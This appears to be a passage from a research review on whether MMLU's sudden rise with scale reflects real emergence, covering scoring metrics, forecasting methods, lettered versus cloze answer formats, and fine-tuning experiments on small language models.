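Another possibility is that small models do change in ways that matter, but in opposite directions on different questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored the models with a version of the Brier score that depends only on the correct answer's share of the probability given to the four options. They counted a question as hard if models below the take-off point did badly on it. Wu and Lo placed that point by eye at about 3 × 10²² FLOPs, a little less than LLaMA-7B's training compute.

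Performance on the easiest questions rose with compute, then fell, then rose again. Performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled below the take-off point, so the average stayed flat until performance on both groups improved above it.

One of the hardest questions begins "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". These are the average probabilities that models below the take-off point gave to its options:

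| Option | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A. Hot to cold, ever | 0.24 |
| B. Cold to hot, ever | 0.29 |
| C. Hot to cold, without external energy | 0.29 |
| D. Cold to hot, without external energy (correct) | 0.18 |

Wu and Lo think the small models missed the word "doesn't", without which C would be right. A model that has learned a little physics but not how to handle the negation would do worse than one that has learned none, and would recover later. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why B is just as popular as C.

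It is also doubtful how much of the pattern reflects knowledge. Wu and Lo define difficulty by the small models' own results, so an "easy" question may be one where the letter a model tends to pick happens to be right. They print the probabilities that three Pythia models gave on twelve sample questions. On average, the model with 70 million parameters gave its top option 44 percent, the one with 160 million gave 57 percent, and the one with 1 billion gave 33 percent. If a model is only guessing, more confidence improves its results where the guess is right and worsens them where it is wrong, and less confidence does the reverse. That alone would produce opposite trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo chose these questions to illustrate the trends, so the averages may not hold for the whole test.

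Their overall results agree with those of Du and colleagues. On MMLU, the continuous score was also flat at first and then rose sharply, even when they used the correct letter's raw probability instead of its share among the four options. But on a BIG-Bench task of questions in Persian, the continuous score improved smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. The scoring explanation works for some tasks, but it doesn't seem to work for MMLU.

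### Could anyone have predicted the rise?

Progress can be smooth without being predictable, because a smooth curve can still bend where nobody expects it to. Researchers may also be able to predict a sharp bend if they know what causes it.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and several others took up the second question in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024). They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including all 57 MMLU subjects, and measured how closely a model's result on each question tracked its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they instead measured the correct answer's share of the probability given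 to the listed options, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high, and right-or-wrong scoring lowered the percentage further. Other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if it spreads the rest evenly over the other three options, but wrong if it puts the remaining 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option for each question, and errors in those predictions don't simply average out. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so switching to it did not restore predictability. This considerably weakens the 2023 paper's claim that continuous metrics make progress both smooth and predictable.

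The probability that is easiest to predict may also be a poor measure of skill. In the earlier foreign policy example, the correct letter, A, had a probability of only 4 percent because most of the probability went to tokens other than the four letters. If the model learned only that one of those letters should come next, A's probability could rise to 31 percent while its share among the four letters stayed the same.

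Other researchers have tried to forecast accuracy directly. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites a 2024 study by David Owen, which found that MMLU scores follow a predictable S-shaped curve. But Wu and Lo point out that such studies usually fit the curve using models whose scores have already started to rise. Forecasting the rise from models that are still at chance is a harder test.

Wu and Lo tried to predict the rise using only models below the point where it begins. They fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, averaged the two and converted the result into accuracy. This method predicted the upturn on MMLU, while an S-shaped curve fitted to the same models missed it. However, they already knew where the upturn was, and the forecast depended on their choice of curve. When they lowered the compute limit for the models they used by about a third, their main version no longer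 captured the trend on MMLU, although a simpler curve still did. This is encouraging evidence that small models' results give some warning of the rise, but nobody has shown that the method can predict a rise before it has been observed.

Forecasts based on pretraining loss have a mixed record. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities if the mix of training data stays the same, but adds that the relationship is not always predictable and does not always run in one direction. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the usual S-shaped formula for assuming that average loss is enough to predict every task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. They also compared MMLU results from two earlier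 projects and found that scores improved as loss fell in both, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed greatly.

The best recent forecasts predict accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used the formula −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*, where *C* is compute and *Q* is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted *A* and *α* separately for each test. For models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used for fitting, the average error was about 1.5 percentage points, compared with more than 4 for methods that first predicted the loss on the correct answer. MMLU was not among their twelve main benchmarks.

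Krajewski and colleagues' method also needs models that score clearly above chance. They excluded every result less than five points above chance because such scores were too noisy to fit, and they found that forecasts were reliable only above a certain amount of compute for each task. The five-point cutoff would have excluded Ada, Babbage and Curie, leaving Davinci as the only GPT-3 model to fit.

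## Whether small models lacked the knowledge or could not use the answer format

The lettered format requires a model to identify the right option and then match it to its letter. A small model might sometimes identify the right option but be unable to match it to its letter, so a score of 25 percent does not by itself show that the model lacks the knowledge.

The cloze format leaves out the letters, so the model doesn't have to match an answer to its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a sociology question from MMLU, which is shown here in both formats with the options slightly shortened. The right answer is C.

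| Lettered format | Cloze format |
|---|---|
| Marx proclaimed that religion would disappear when: | Marx proclaimed that religion would disappear when: |
| A. church attendance fell below 15% | |
| B. people believed more in science and technology | |
| C. a socialist revolution ended the need for capitalist ideology | |
| D. moral individualism took hold | |
| Answer: | Answer: |
| *The code compares the letters A, B, C and D* | *The code compares the full texts of the four options* |

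In the cloze format, the model never sees the options together. The scoring code adds each option's text after "Answer:" and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Long options would usually lose, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, so researchers correct for length. For MMLU, *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) divides the log probability by the number of characters. For example, a 20-character option with a log probability of −10 is more probable than a 60-character option with a log probability of −24, but the longer option wins after the correction because it scores −0.4 per character and the shorter one scores −0.5.

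OpenAI's researchers had already used the cloze format for GPT-3 in 2020 because, as Gu and colleagues note, it gave much better results. Even the small GPT-3 models scored well above chance on HellaSwag, which also normally uses the cloze format. The contrast between HellaSwag and MMLU in the 2020 results was therefore partly a contrast between two formats.

### What small models score without the letters

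Gu and colleagues tested 15 open models in both formats and reported the better score for each. On MMLU, eight models did better in the cloze format:

| Model | Cloze score (percent) | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 31.1 | 6.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 33.4 | 8.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 33.6 | 8.6 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 37.7 | 12.7 |
| RPJ-INCITE-7B | 40.1 | 15.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 40.5 | 15.5 |
| MPT-7B | 40.6 | 15.6 |
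| Falcon-7B | 42.1 | 17.1 |

These margins are far too large to be sampling noise. The Pythia models are especially informative because *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that the whole family scored at chance in the lettered format. Pythia-6.7B is also about the size of Curie, the GPT-3 model that scored 26.0 percent.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison, for which ten models with 7 billion parameters were trained from different random starting values but were otherwise identical. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9 percent in the lettered format and 37.5 percent in the cloze format. Cloze scores rose almost steadily during training. Their rank correlation with a constantly rising sequence was 0.95, compared with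 0.09 for lettered scores, so the lettered format gave almost no sign that the models were learning.

Lieberum and colleagues found a smaller gap in Chinchilla, one of the three model families that Wei and colleagues used as evidence for emergence. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26 percent when graded on its choice of letter and 32 percent when graded on the text of the options. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 25 and 27 percent.

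Cloze scores are an imperfect measure of knowledge because a model could gain a few points by favouring options worded like right answers, without using the question. Scoring the options with the question removed would show how much this matters. This bias seems unlikely to explain a lead of 12 to 17 points, but it could easily explain the smallest Chinchilla's lead of two points.

### When models learn to use the letters

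Madaan and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer and tracked its lettered and cloze scores. The lettered score jumped at about 800 billion tokens and then overtook the cloze score. The probability the model assigned to the correct answer jumped too, so right-or-wrong scoring did not cause the jump.

Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but at about 400 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, compared with 6 × 10²² for the 13-billion model, so models don't learn the format at a fixed amount of compute. Training data may explain part of the difference, because this version of OLMo's pretraining mix included instruction data (examples of requests with good responses). The earlier OLMo-7B in the table above trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens and still did better without the letters.

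The order reverses among large models. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7 percent in the lettered format and 60.6 percent in the cloze format. A model that can use the letters benefits from comparing the options directly. The cloze format also works badly for some questions, such as those with "none of the above" as an option.

A simple calculation helps to show what the two formats measure. Suppose a model finds the right option with probability *k*, converts it to the right letter with probability *m*, and otherwise guesses. Its lettered accuracy is then

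*mk* + (1 − *m*) × 0.25

If the cloze score is a fair estimate of *k*, the ten 7-billion-parameter models have *k* = 0.375 and an *m* of about 0.07. *m* could equally be zero, because MMLU's answer key is uneven. The same calculation gives an *m* of 1.5 for Llama 3 70B, which is impossible for a probability. The cloze format must therefore understate what large models can do, and it is a better guide to small models.

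The answer format explains only part of the difference between small and large models. Even in the cloze format, Llama 3 70B scored almost 30 points higher than Pythia-1B. The small models had less knowledge, though not as little as their scores suggested when they had to answer with a letter.

Newer models seem to have largely overcome the difficulty with lettered answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a later generation of OLMo, gives MMLU scores only in the lettered format because all the models it compares score much higher that way.

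### How Chinchilla picks a letter

Lieberum and colleagues also tested letter matching on its own, using multiple-choice questions that required no factual knowledge. The prompt asked about a random token, and the model only had to pick the option containing it. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla did better than chance, while the two smaller models did not. This is the most direct evidence that the small models couldn't do the matching.

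Lieberum and colleagues then looked for the parts of Chinchilla that select the right letter. They studied its attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads carry information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. Others, which they call "correct letter" heads, use this information to find the matching letter and make it more probable. In total, 32 of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 other components accounted for 80 percent of the direct positive effect on the right letter.

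The mechanism is partly specific to the letters A to D. The correct letter heads worked less well when the options were labelled with random letters, and Chinchilla did badly when they were labelled with numbers. The analysis used only six MMLU subjects on which Chinchilla was particularly strong, so the findings may not apply to questions it often gets wrong.

Matching a letter to an option sounds much simpler than answering questions about professional law, so it is odd that it should take 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues think multiple-choice questions are probably just rare in the training data. If they are right, smaller models should learn the skill when trained on more of these questions.

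### The same problem on other tests

Psychologists have long had this problem with children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the instructions. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether such side demands hurt weaker models more. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, easier and harder versions of four kinds of task.

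Their grammar test closely resembles the two MMLU formats. In the harder version, the researchers listed two sentences in the prompt and asked the model to answer "1" or "2" for the more grammatical one. In the easier version, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Models generally did better in the easier version, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance when answering with a number.

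The link between model size and the gap was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and analogies, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Pythia's gap, however, stayed fairly flat across sizes on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training. Its abilities showed up earlier on the easier versions. They did not test MMLU, but their results make it less surprising that its format hides some of what small models know.

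### Giving every model the same practice

If small models mainly lack practice with the format, then practice should move the point at which MMLU scores start to rise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with 56 base models, which are models without later training to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted the scores with

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r*

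where *A* is accuracy, *C* is training compute and *r* is the chance level. The point of emergence is *c*ₑ. Below it, accuracy stays flat, and above it, accuracy rises in a straight line with log *C*, at a slope of *α*. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. On MMLU, this lead was more than seven points.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same 100,000 or so questions from other multiple-choice tests. Many older models that had scored at chance gained ten points or more, while newer models improved much less, so the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant. When the researchers fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies, the fine-tuned models led by about as much as the newer models originally had. They concluded that the newer models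 had already practised tasks of this kind during pretraining.

ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, in which older and newer models did about equally well. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both tests in the lettered format, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU, and fine-tuning again removed the lead. Switching MMLU to the cloze format also removed the newer models' lead.

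The lettered versions of ARC and HellaSwag also showed emergence, even with the Brier score. Since the content of the questions hadn't changed, this is strong evidence that the answer format can cause a flat stretch in scores. It also supports the earlier finding that the turn on MMLU remains under a continuous metric.

To see how far practice moves the turning point, the researchers tested only the older models, repeatedly during fine-tuning. At first, MMLU scores started to rise at about 10²² FLOPs, the compute used for Pythia-6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they started to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the compute used for Pythia-410M. The turning point fell by a factor of about 17. A straight line through the scores now explained 95 percent of the variation, up from 63 percent.

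However, models below a certain scale still scored near chance, even after practising on tens of thousands of questions. They may have known too little to benefit, or they may have needed more practice.

### Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or add it?

Training on 100,000 questions with answers might teach a model facts as well as the answer format. The same objection applies to the 2020 UnifiedQA scores, since those models had trained on question-answering data.

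The practice set of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues contains about 30 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the 300 billion that GPT-3 trained on, so it probably added little knowledge across 57 subjects. The cloze scores are better evidence that small models already had some knowledge, because they show that these models can beat chance on MMLU without fine-tuning. Practice doesn't help much if a model has little knowledge to use, and fine-tuning did little for the smallest models in the 2020 paper, such as RoBERTa-base.

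None of this rules out some added knowledge or a general improvement in weighing options. The answer format also doesn't seem to be the only obstacle, since it would probably have held back scores on RACE, the reading test Du and colleagues used, as well.

The objection is stronger against *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models on MMLU's test questions and then scored them on its smaller validation set. Both sets cover the same 57 subjects, so some of the improvement could come from learning relevant facts.

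Their aim was to forecast the turning point, and for that it matters less why fine-tuning works. They used partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an open copy of LLaMA, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning moved the turning point towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. They described this with

*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *E* is the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants fitted to the data. Setting *D* to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

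They fitted the formula using only the 3-billion-parameter models, all of which scored at chance on MMLU with few-shot prompting. It predicted the pretraining loss at which models begin to score above chance to within 0.1. The forecast still worked when they used only models trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs, although the first model to score above chance needed 4.3 times as much compute. On a test of school mathematics, they could forecast across a 3.9-fold increase in compute, but on two other tests the increase was only about twofold.

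This is a stronger result than a curve fitted after the rise, although Snell and colleagues could check their method against an answer they already had. They say they don't know why fine-tuning moves the turning point. It might bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused.

Fine-tuning also raised the flat part of the curve slightly. They attribute most of this gain to models learning which answers are most common. On MMLU, a preference for the letter D is enough to add a couple of points.

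### Is learning the format partly luck?

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a jump between two sizes might partly reflect a lucky or unlucky run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, gave each new random values in its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions.

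When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored near 0 percent. At 10 percent, the copies split into a group near 0 and a group at 25 percent or higher. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around chance or better. A model three times as large did so when MMLU questions made up only 10 percent of the mixture. The split also appeared in the models' loss on the answers, which is a continuous metric, so right-or-wrong scoring did not create it.

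The scores near 0 show that this experiment measures a more basic skill than the one the small GPT-3 models may have lacked. The failed copies of Qwen didn't give valid answers at all, but they would still have scored about 25 percent under the original scoring. Many of the successful copies did no better than guessing. Replacing two layers of a trained model is also very different from training 80 models from scratch, and the mixture contained far more multiple-choice questions than ordinary web text would.

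The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained from scratch showed no such split. All ten finished close to chance on the lettered format, with a standard deviation of half a point. Their training may have stopped too early, since 210 billion tokens is well short of the point where the 13-billion-parameter model improved. Luck might affect when a model learns the format, but it can't easily explain why small models in so many families scored at chance.

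Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained ten Pythia models from scratch at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million. Each model that succeeded improved abruptly at a random point in training, and larger models did so earlier on average.

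The improvement came when attention heads learned which parts of the text to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump gave it most of the new ability. Chinchilla's correct letter heads also depend on attending to the right place, so letter matching could plausibly arise in the same way. But Baherwani and colleagues studied much simpler tasks than MMLU.

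### Can anyone still test the original models?

The best test would be to give Ada, Babbage and Curie the same questions in the cloze format. Outside researchers can no longer do this, because OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. The replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, are different models, so testing them couldn't settle the question for the originals.

The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison between Curie and the fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, which scored 17 points higher. Curie is probably the same size. Without a cloze score for Curie, it is unclear how much of that difference came from knowledge Curie already had.
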